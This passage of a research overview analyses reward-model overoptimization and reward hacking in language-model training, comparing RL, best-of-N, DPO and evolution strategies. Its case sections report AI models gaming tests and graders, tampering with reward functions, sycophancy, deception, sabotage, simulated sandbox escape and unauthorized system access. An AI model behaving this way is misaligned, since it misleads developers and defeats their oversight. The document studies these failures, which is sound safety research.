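Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters. For RL, the same α fit every proxy and only β fell with size, so a larger proxy weakened the decline but didn't make the initial gain faster.

More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing even odds every time, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and four passes reduced it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the gain came from the new comparisons rather than the extra training steps.

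Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size mattered less than they expected. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Results from only two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

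### Reinforcement learning compared with best-of-N

RL had a far larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-N did when it reached the same gold score, and also when it began to overoptimize. Best-of-N always selects from the starting policy's outputs, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In RL, each update starts from the policy that the last update produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of RL's divergence may be unrelated to the reward, because a policy can change its wording without changing its score.

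When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence, RL and best-of-N looked much more alike. RL initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing optimization pressure within one method, but misleading for comparing it between methods. Best-of-N reaches 10 nats by choosing from about 60,000 samples per prompt, while an RL run at 10 nats may have done much less selecting.

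The most surprising result is that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues used no penalty in most of their RL runs. When they added a strong one, the policy settled at a smaller distance, much as if they had stopped training early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

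This suggests that the penalty fails to steer the policy toward better responses at the same distance. The penalty can still be useful, since stopping early helps if the gold score is about to fall. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, so even the runs without a penalty had some restraint.

### Abrupt failures in simulated control tasks

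In other experiments, larger policies did exploit proxies more. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents from scratch in four simulators, covering road traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies and varied the number of parameters by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. For four of these, the drop was abrupt, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

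In the clearest example, a neural network controls a car joining a motorway from a slip road. The developers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slightly slows the traffic. Above a certain size, the network instead stops the car on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway never have to brake. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time because the stopped car doesn't reach its destination.

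Testing only the smaller networks would have given no warning, because the harmful behaviour was a different strategy, not a stronger version of the old one. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues found that it was positive in most of their cases of reward hacking, even in fully trained agents.

Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward.

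Two of the five failures depend on a debatable definition of the true reward. In the blood-sugar simulator, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because their true reward is the cost of treatment. At the prices they use, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, yet the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. Some patients would prefer the lower risk despite the higher cost. In the pandemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored worse only because the true reward includes the political cost of acting before the danger is visible.

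The traffic results don't have this problem, but they seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered. This is probably because the two experiments varied different things. Both GPT-3 policies could already write competently before RL began, and one was only five times as large as the other. Pan and colleagues' networks started with no skills, so their size could determine whether they could learn the exploit.

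### Training on preferences without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference comparisons. They rely on the earlier formula for the best KL-regularized policy, rearranged to give the score:

R(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Training can therefore use β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score in the preference formula, and adjust the policy until preferred responses have higher scores than rejected ones. The best-known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). IPO and SLiC use the same expression with different loss functions.

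Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used three direct alignment methods with seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL constraint did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. No example had been repeated by that point, so repetition can't have caused the decline.

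Larger models did better here. The smallest moved furthest from its starting point and its performance declined almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Pan and colleagues found the opposite, but the result fits Gao and colleagues' findings on reward-model size. In DPO and related methods, the policy is also the reward model, so a larger network improves both the proxy and the optimizer.

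Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited information in a set of comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, equally likely at the start, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving each of them 50 per cent, or by giving each of them 1 per cent and C the remaining 98. The data contain no information about whether C is any good. With real text, nearly every possible response is missing from the comparisons, as C is here. In the experiments, probability shifted to such responses even in a toy problem with a single comparison.

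Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor how accurately the policy's implied scores ranked preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these standard training measurements were not useful for predicting its decline. Length was one feature the models exploited, but the win rate still declined when a length penalty was added.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula fit these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-N formula, fit about as well. The data confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they can't determine the exact shape of the curve. GPT-4's judgments are also a proxy for human ones, so a fall in win rate means that GPT-4 chose the summaries less often, though people may not have.

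### How much pressure can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no simple formula for how much. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for one, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected responses from a 4-billion-parameter chat model and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any N.

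This peak grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raises the peak by slightly less than the one before. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation between ten training sizes (R² = 0.992). Growth proportional to √M or M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571 respectively.

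Plain log M fit about as well as √(log M) for practical purposes, with an R² of 0.990. For M between 600 and 300,000, curves for the two formulas that start and end at the same points never differ by more than about 4 per cent of the total rise. With noisy labels, log M fit the smallest proxy slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fit the larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin. The experiment is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root in the formula.

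The reason for expecting a square root is a theorem. If the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy with KL divergence K can gain more than

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

on average, where p is the share of all responses that are suitable for a given prompt. The limit from K is the one in the last section. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data say nothing about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

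The two limits are equal when K is about log(2pM). Beyond that point, more KL divergence can't raise the bound, so by this theory the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many comparisons allow about 2.3 more nats of useful KL divergence. For best-of-N, where K is roughly log N, the useful number of samples grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

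That relationship comes from the theorem. Aouad and colleagues fit the height of the gold peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurred. The theorem explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data. Its average therefore equals the average gold reward under any policy it guides, so optimizing it harder can never lower the average gold reward. A real reward model is not such an estimate, and its errors on unfamiliar responses can make the gold score fall.

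Two features of the experiment limit how far its results generalize. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts, and a team that collected more labels for the same prompts might gain less. Aouad and colleagues also selected among sampled responses, or reweighted them by an exponential of the proxy score to imitate KL-regularized RL, instead of training a policy. A trained policy can produce responses that would never appear among 8,192 samples, and the proxy may be most wrong on those responses.

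### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

Commercial training has no gold model, so developers usually learn about overoptimization from its symptoms. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's account of the episode describes several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

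The episode shows how a flawed proxy can pass a test that shares its flaw. Users' ratings rewarded agreement, and a trial that measured whether users liked the model would tend to favour agreement too. But the episode is weak evidence about the effect of more optimization, because OpenAI changed the reward itself, whereas Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and increased optimization. GPT-4o's proxy may simply have become worse, in which case the same amount of training as before would have been enough to cause the problem.

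### Reward hacking in coding environments

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more controlled experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. They gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected, but it also began to deceive and attempt sabotage in situations unrelated to the coding rewards. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment.

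In the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, the policy gets worse at the task that the proxy scores. Here the damage also appeared in other tasks, which the proxy did not score. Safety training on chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat-style tests, but problems remained when it worked as an agent.

One remedy changed only the training prompt, adding a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but the misbehaviour largely failed to spread. Strict instructions not to cheat had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder. A plausible reason is that rewarding cheating also reinforces disobedience, but only if the prompt forbids cheating.

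This technique is called inoculation prompting. In an earlier study from October 2025, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating under prompts that asked for cheating. The model did not learn to cheat when it wasn't asked to. The technique changes how the model generalizes from the same rewards, without changing the proxy or the optimization pressure. It does not help a developer who mainly wants code that works.

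The researchers supplied the hints, so the experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often ordinary training would teach a model to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom looked for the same effect outside Anthropic's training system and found it to some extent.

The starting model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each built into its own faulty checker. Qwen models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly unless prompted to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models became much better at finding others whether or not they were prompted to look, while Qwen models did so only when prompted. The same flawed reward can therefore be nearly harmless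 for one model and quickly exploited by another, which a theory based on the reward alone would not predict.

### Anthropic's 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such flaws in the company's own training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on the model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits and changed the environments.

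In April the developer froze its training environments for about a month to check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks. Flawed proxies were therefore common even though the developer was already screening for them, but the figure doesn't measure how many environments a model could cheat. Some of the flawed environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

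To study the possible effects of these flaws, Anthropic trained a model in its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulated tasks, some based on real security incidents from that summer. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

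The before-and-after comparison is strong evidence that this training caused the change, but it is less clear whether the exploits or the further RL on similar tasks were responsible. Only a matched run on 80 sound environments could separate the two effects. The experiment also used a concentrated mixture of faulty environments, so it doesn't show how much misbehaviour a few faulty ones among many sound ones would cause. Another language model generated the results of every action in the tests, and the trained model might have acted differently on real systems.

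Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to real incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to computer systems during security evaluations. The experiment makes this plausible but can't establish it. In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It also reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed any sign of misalignment this severe.

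### When cheating distorts the measurement

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that write answers to match the automated tests, or tamper with the tests, sometimes against explicit instructions. It cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A developer who reads that reasoning could catch many such cases, but a program that records only whether the tests passed would count them as successes.

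In June 2026 the evaluation organization METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR was testing a finished model, so these results don't show how much training pressure produced the cheating, or whether less training would have produced less of it.

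## Does gradient descent exploit a proxy more than hill-climbing does?

Gradient descent might find a proxy's flaws faster than trial and error because a gradient gives a slope for every parameter, while each trial gives only one score. Whether it does depends on which slopes it uses. Optimizers in current use have four kinds of access to a proxy.

| Access | What the optimizer uses | What it changes |
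|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | slopes of the score with respect to the output | the model's parameters, or the output itself |
| Policy gradient | scores of outputs, and slopes of the model's own log-probabilities | the model's parameters |
| Parameter search | scores of randomly altered copies of the model | the model's parameters |
| Output selection | scores of outputs | only which output the user gets |

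PPO and GRPO use policy gradients, evolution strategies (ES) search over parameters, and best-of-N selects outputs. All of these methods use only the value of the score. Only a reward gradient also depends on how the scorer computes the score, so only a reward gradient can exploit errors in the scorer's slopes as well as its values.

### Gradients through a reward model

Reward gradients are practical for image generators. A typical generator turns a prompt and random noise into pixels through a series of smooth calculations. A reward model turns the pixels into a score, such as a prediction of how attractive people would find the picture. Backpropagation can run from the score through the pixels to the generator's parameters, and each training step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the score fastest.

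A picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, consists of 786,432 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the score has a slope of either +0.001 or −0.001 in each number, with no pattern to the signs. The gradient gives the sign for every number. Moving each number by 0.01 in its favourable direction raises the score by 7.9, and people would hardly notice the change to the picture. If each number moves by 0.01 in a random direction instead, the effects mostly cancel and the score changes by about 0.009. The best of a million such random changes raises it by only 0.04.

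Real reward models are not linear, and a generator cannot adjust each picture freely because the same parameters produce all of them. But the example shows how following a reward gradient can combine a huge number of tiny errors, which random trials would almost never do. Some flaws are cruder, such as an aesthetic score computed from the picture alone. Because the score does not depend on the prompt, enough training could produce attractive pictures of the wrong thing.

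Image models can also exploit a reward model without its gradient. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking in image models trained with GRPO, such as exaggerated style and deformed objects. These exploits often occur where the reward model is most uncertain. *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026) presents a method that leaves the generator unchanged and searches over its input noise using only reward scores. Its target is the generator's usual distribution of pictures, reweighted in favour of high reward, which is also the form of the KL-regularized optimum in RLHF. An optimizer that reached such a target exactly would produce overrated pictures equally often with or without gradients.

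Reward gradients are much harder to use on text because tokens are discrete. A slight change in the parameters either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with a different one, so the gradient of the score can't be passed back through that choice to the model. This is why RLHF uses policy gradients even when the reward model is differentiable. The pixel example therefore does not carry over directly to PPO or GRPO.

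### Climbing and sampling at the same score

A fair comparison of optimizers holds the proxy score constant, because a stronger optimizer reaches higher scores, and high scores can be harmful however the optimizer reached them. To compare climbing with sampling, an experimenter can draw many random points and keep those whose proxy score falls in a narrow band. The experimenter then moves a second set of random points uphill on the proxy for a while and keeps those that end in the same band. If the points that were moved uphill have lower true values, climbing exploits the proxy more than sampling does.

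In an informal test, programmers used small neural networks for both the true function and the proxy. They trained the proxy on the true function's values at 50 points, then moved a million random points uphill on the proxy for 50 steps. At equal proxy scores, the moved points had lower true values than the random points. When the programmers trained the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values, the result reversed.

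Splitting the proxy into true value plus error explains the reversal. Suppose the true value at x is x, and the error is 0.01 × sin(1000x). The proxy is never off by more than 0.01, but the error's slope swings between −10 and 10, while the true slope is 1. Gradient ascent climbs the nearest ripple and stops near its top, where the proxy always exceeds the true value by about 0.01. At random points, the errors average out to zero. Nearly all of the proxy gain from gradient ascent is therefore error, although the loss is tiny because the error is tiny.

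Now suppose the proxy's slopes are exactly right, but its values are off by an amount that doesn't change as a point climbs. Suppose also that this offset and the true value are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A random point with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true value of 1, because half of its score is offset on average. A point that starts with a score of 1 has an expected true value of 0.5. If it then climbs to a score of 2, its true value also rises by 1, so its expected true value is 1.5.

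Reward models learn from judgments of whole outputs, which doesn't ensure that their gradients with respect to those outputs are accurate. This is a problem for image generators trained with those gradients. A policy gradient uses only the scores of responses sampled from the policy, so errors in the reward model's gradients can't distort its updates in the same way. It can still reinforce any response whose score is too high.

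### Nonsense symbols in a conciseness task

The closest match to the question in language-model training is a comparison of GRPO with ES, since both change the parameters and both use only scores. In the version of ES that Qiu and colleagues use, one round changes the parameters θ by

θ ← θ + α × average of (z × ε)

Each noisy copy of the model has parameters θ + σε, where ε is the copy's own random vector, with one number per parameter, and σ is a constant that sets the size of the noise. A copy's z is its score minus the average score of all the copies, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If copies in which a certain parameter was raised tend to score above average, the products of z and ε for that parameter are mostly positive, and the parameter goes up. The constant α sets the size of the step. Every copy answers by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token,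 so the noise in the parameters is the only source of variation.

Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give concise answers, using a reward that measured brevity but not correctness. With no KL penalty or a very weak one (β of 0 or 0.01), GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. They saw no such exploit in the ES runs, which had no KL penalty. Their results after 1,000 iterations are averages over four runs per setting, excluding models that had hacked the reward.

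| Method | Average reward | KL divergence | Hacking seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.86 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | no |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.27 | no |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.81 | no |

The best ES setting slightly beat the best GRPO setting, 0.919 to 0.911, at about half the KL divergence. Neither showed reward hacking, so this comparison doesn't show which method is more prone to it. The evidence about hacking comes from the settings with weaker penalties, where the averages include only the runs that did not hack the reward.

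Four runs is also a very small sample. GRPO's KL divergence varied so much between runs that the gap between 1.59 and 0.81 is less than two standard errors. And if ES hacked the reward in one run out of four on average, there would still be a 10 per cent chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs. The experiment used one model and one task, with a reward that was unusually easy to exploit.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what ES optimizes. GRPO raises the average score of a single model, whereas ES raises the average score across a neighbourhood of models around it. For example, honest answers might earn 0.85 with or without noise in the parameters. An exploit might earn 1, but if only 60 per cent of the noisy copies still produce it and the rest earn 0.5, its neighbourhood averages 0.8 and ES moves towards honest answers. If 90 per cent of the copies keep the exploit,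 the average is 0.95 and ES moves towards the exploit.

ES is thus protected only against fragile exploits. Qiu and colleagues expect hacked solutions to be fragile in general, but they acknowledge that there is not yet direct evidence for their account of ES. Nonsense symbols may not be a fragile exploit, since a model that answers everything with the same symbol could be quite hard to disturb. One could test this by adding ES's noise to a GRPO model that has learned the exploit and checking whether its score drops.

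They also offer an explanation based on exploration. GRPO samples every token at random, so if a high-scoring symbol has a 1 per cent chance of being the first token, about ten responses in a thousand begin with it, and GRPO reinforces them. ES uses greedy decoding, so the symbol appears only if noise makes it the most probable token. If this is the main reason, the advantage comes more from how ES generates answers than from the absence of gradients, and GRPO should gain some of it by sampling less randomly.

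### Forgetting and drift

A reward for short answers, or for solving one kind of puzzle, leaves out everything else the model can do. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about making a target number from a few given ones. During training, they also tested it on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue. ES came close to its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations. After that, HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10 per cent below its best level, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

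Abdi and colleagues also ranked the two methods differently from Qiu and colleagues, who had found ES ahead of GRPO on Countdown. GRPO won seven of eight comparisons on two small models, six of them by about 4 points or less. The seventh was Countdown on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where ES reached 15.2 per cent and GRPO 37.6. For the same model and puzzle, Qiu and colleagues reported 16.8 for ES and at most 14.9 for GRPO. The two teams almost agree about ES here and disagree about GRPO, which suggests that the ranking depends on how well each team got GRPO to work. (On the small Qwen model their ES scores differ too, 37.3 against 53.0.)

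In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared ES and GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and four tasks. When they trained a fresh model on each task, 300 iterations of ES beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. When they trained one model on the tasks in sequence, 300 iterations of ES per task made the model lose what it had learned earlier, so they cut the number to 100.

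After the whole sequence, the ES model's parameters had moved 173 units from their starting point, 94 times as far as the GRPO model's 1.84. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ES lost 3.7 points and GRPO gained 0.8. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

Most of the distance that ES covers has nothing to do with the reward. If no parameter affected the score, the z values would be random, and the parameters would wander with a squared distance of about

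α² × T × d / N

after T rounds, where d is the number of parameters and N the number of noisy copies. With α at 0.00075, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, 100 rounds give a distance of 87 and 400 rounds give 173. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task and 173.0 after the fourth. A formula that ignores the reward completely predicts how far ES moves, almost to the decimal point. In an idealized version of the problem, less than one part in 100 million of each step's squared length lies along the true gradient, but the useful part adds up from round to round because it keeps pointing the same way.

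The drift earns no reward, so any damage it does is accidental rather than a result of exploiting the proxy. ES can therefore exploit the proxy less than gradient descent on a given task and still leave the model worse overall. Using more copies reduces the drift, but halving it takes four times as many copies and four times the compute.

The same figures help in judging the neighbourhood explanation. At the noise level Hoy and colleagues used, each copy lies about 95 units from the centre, far more than the 1.84 units that GRPO moved over all of its training. But almost all of that distance is perpendicular to the direction GRPO took, and the noise along that direction is typically about 0.0015 units. ES therefore hardly smooths the score along GRPO's path, and it disfavours an exploit at the end of that path only if random changes in the other directions break the exploit.

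Hoy and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 to explain why GRPO forgets so little. In *RL's Razor*, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting correlated with KL divergence from the original model. Howard Chen and colleagues attributed GRPO's stability more to training on the model's own responses than to a KL penalty. A method that can only reinforce what the model already produces has limited scope for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Hoy and colleagues' measurements fit this. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 nats under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, though the figures varied a lot between their three runs.

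Qiu and colleagues reported low KL divergence for ES, but they measured it on the task they were training on. Hoy and colleagues also found slightly lower divergence for ES than for GRPO on the first task they trained, but higher divergence on the tasks they weren't training. The two results are compatible, and a team that tracks divergence only on its training prompts would miss the drift on other tasks.

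Forgetting under ES may not be inevitable. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that a model's parameters can move a long way without changing much of what it does, and that held-out tests did not always show catastrophic forgetting. This is plausible if most directions in parameter space have no effect on behaviour, but it remains unclear how far the parameters can move before behaviour changes.

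### Exploits found without gradients

Trial-and-error search has long exploited flawed scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, an evolutionary program was supposed to repair faulty sorting software, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The repaired software passed by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, an evolved program deleted the file that held the correct answers and then received a perfect score.

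In newer systems a language model proposes the changes, which makes each trial far less random. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a model to edit a program, scores the results and builds on the best. The mathematician Terence Tao has described using it to look for arrangements of points with certain equal distances. The checker counted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this without using a gradient of the score, by placing many of the points almost on top of each other so that the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect.

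In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of searching for loopholes, with the same number of generated responses for each. They built 72 simulated settings, each with written rules and a score. In one, the goal was to buy a plane ticket as cheaply as possible. For 32 settings, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 had invented loopholes in realistic institutions, and the last 20 moved these loopholes to fictional worlds. They never asked the model to find loopholes. The model proposed a strategy, a second language model worked out the consequences in the simulation and scored them, and a judge checked which known loopholes the model had found.

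| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

The evolutionary search here combines text and uses a language model to mutate it, so it is not ES. Reinforcement learning, which used a version of GRPO, found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but best-of-N and evolutionary search each found more than it did in the fictional worlds. Liu, Mou and colleagues stress the first result and conclude that parameter updates beat other search, but their figures support this only for the real regulations. They suggest that a planted loophole is quickly found and exhausted, while real regulations contain many loopholes that interact, and continued training can move from one to the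 next.

The comparison is slightly uneven because best-of-N ran in a single pass, while reinforcement learning ran in rounds. After each round, the software wrote a patch for every loophole that reinforcement learning had exploited and added it to the next prompt, which pushed the search toward new loopholes. Best-of-N had no patches. The percentages measure the share of known loopholes each method found, not how much harm its strategies would do. They depend on a language model's judgment, which agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 checked pairs.

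They also tried several ways to make reinforcement learning find fewer loopholes. The most effective was sampling less randomly, which lowered the share of loopholes found in three of the settings from 70 to 57 per cent. We would expect this if exploration explains the nonsense symbols, but the effect is modest.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats hacking through weights, selection and prompts as one mechanism: optimization makes a proxy's rare mistakes common. On this view, the methods differ in which behaviours they can reach and in how easily people can inspect and control the result. Inspection can be much easier with GEPA, a 2025 method that improves a model's prompt instead of its parameters. An exploit it finds may appear as a plain-English instruction, which a developer can read and delete. With best-of-N, the exploit does not persist beyond the selected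 output.

Training stores the exploit in the parameters, where it can affect other tasks. Liu, Mou and colleagues trained a model only on the real regulations and then tested it on the invented and fictional ones. At its best checkpoint, the share of planted loopholes it found was over 15 percentage points higher than for models trained directly on those settings.

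## How does overfitting differ from overoptimization?

Overfitting means doing better on the data used for fitting or selection than on fresh data from the same source. Overoptimization means the proxy score keeps rising while the intended objective falls. In both cases the score overstates how good the model is, but testing on fresh data from the same source reveals only overfitting.

Suppose a team trains a policy against a reward model. The policy's average reward is 0.90 on its training prompts and 0.82 on new prompts from the same source. Experts rate the answers to the new prompts on the same scale, and their average rating is 0.60. The drop of 0.08 between training prompts and new prompts is overfitting. The remaining gap of 0.22 between the reward model's scores and the experts' ratings is error in the proxy, and scoring more new prompts with the same reward model would not reveal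 it. The policy is also overoptimized if an earlier checkpoint had a lower proxy score but a higher expert rating, such as 0.70.

Testing on fresh data doesn't reveal the error in a proxy that is wrong in the same way everywhere. The CoastRunners agent would presumably score just as well in a new game by circling the same lagoon. More data of the same kind reduces overfitting, but reducing overoptimization of a wrong proxy requires a better proxy or less optimization.

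In post-training, a reward model can overfit the comparisons it is trained on, a policy can overfit its training prompts, and developers can overfit a benchmark by choosing models by their scores on it.

### Chance patterns in a reward model

Suppose that in each of 20 comparisons, one of the two responses opens with the same meaningless phrase. There is about a 2 per cent chance that people will prefer the response with the phrase at least 15 times by luck alone. Among 1,000 such phrases, about 21 will be preferred this often, and a large reward model can learn to reward them. Fresh comparisons would expose the error, because responses with these phrases would win only about half the time. But if people really prefer a flattering opening, fresh comparisons will show the same preference, even if the developers don't want flattery.

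A policy trained on this reward model can learn the lucky phrases and use them on new prompts, where they will score highly again, so testing the policy on fresh prompts can't reveal that the reward model has overfitted. The team also has to test the reward model on fresh comparisons.

A reward model can have low average error on responses like those it was trained on and still lead to a policy with high regret.

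### Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates

Developers hill-climb on a benchmark when they keep only those changes to the training data or settings that raise its score. Suppose they have 1,000 independent candidates, and each has a 50 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error of one candidate's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 57 per cent. This is 7 points above its real ability, and on fresh questions we should expect it to score 50 per cent.

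The number of questions affects the inflation more than the number of candidates does. A million candidates would raise the inflation only from 7 points to 11, but on a 30-question exam, just ten candidates would inflate the top score by about 14 points.

In practice, candidates are rarely independent, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right. If the random errors in any two scores have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation for 1,000 candidates falls by half, to about 3.6 points.

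The winner may also be more accurate than most of the other candidates. If the candidates' true accuracies vary around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the winner scores about 60 per cent on average and has a true accuracy of about 55. Its score is 5 points too high, but it is still 5 points more accurate than the average candidate. A choice that overfits a benchmark can therefore still be a good one, whereas overoptimization by definition means that the result has got worse.

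### When each attempt builds on the last

In this example, the developers chose all the candidates before seeing any scores. Overfitting can be much worse when data analysis is adaptive, meaning that earlier results influence what the analyst tries next.

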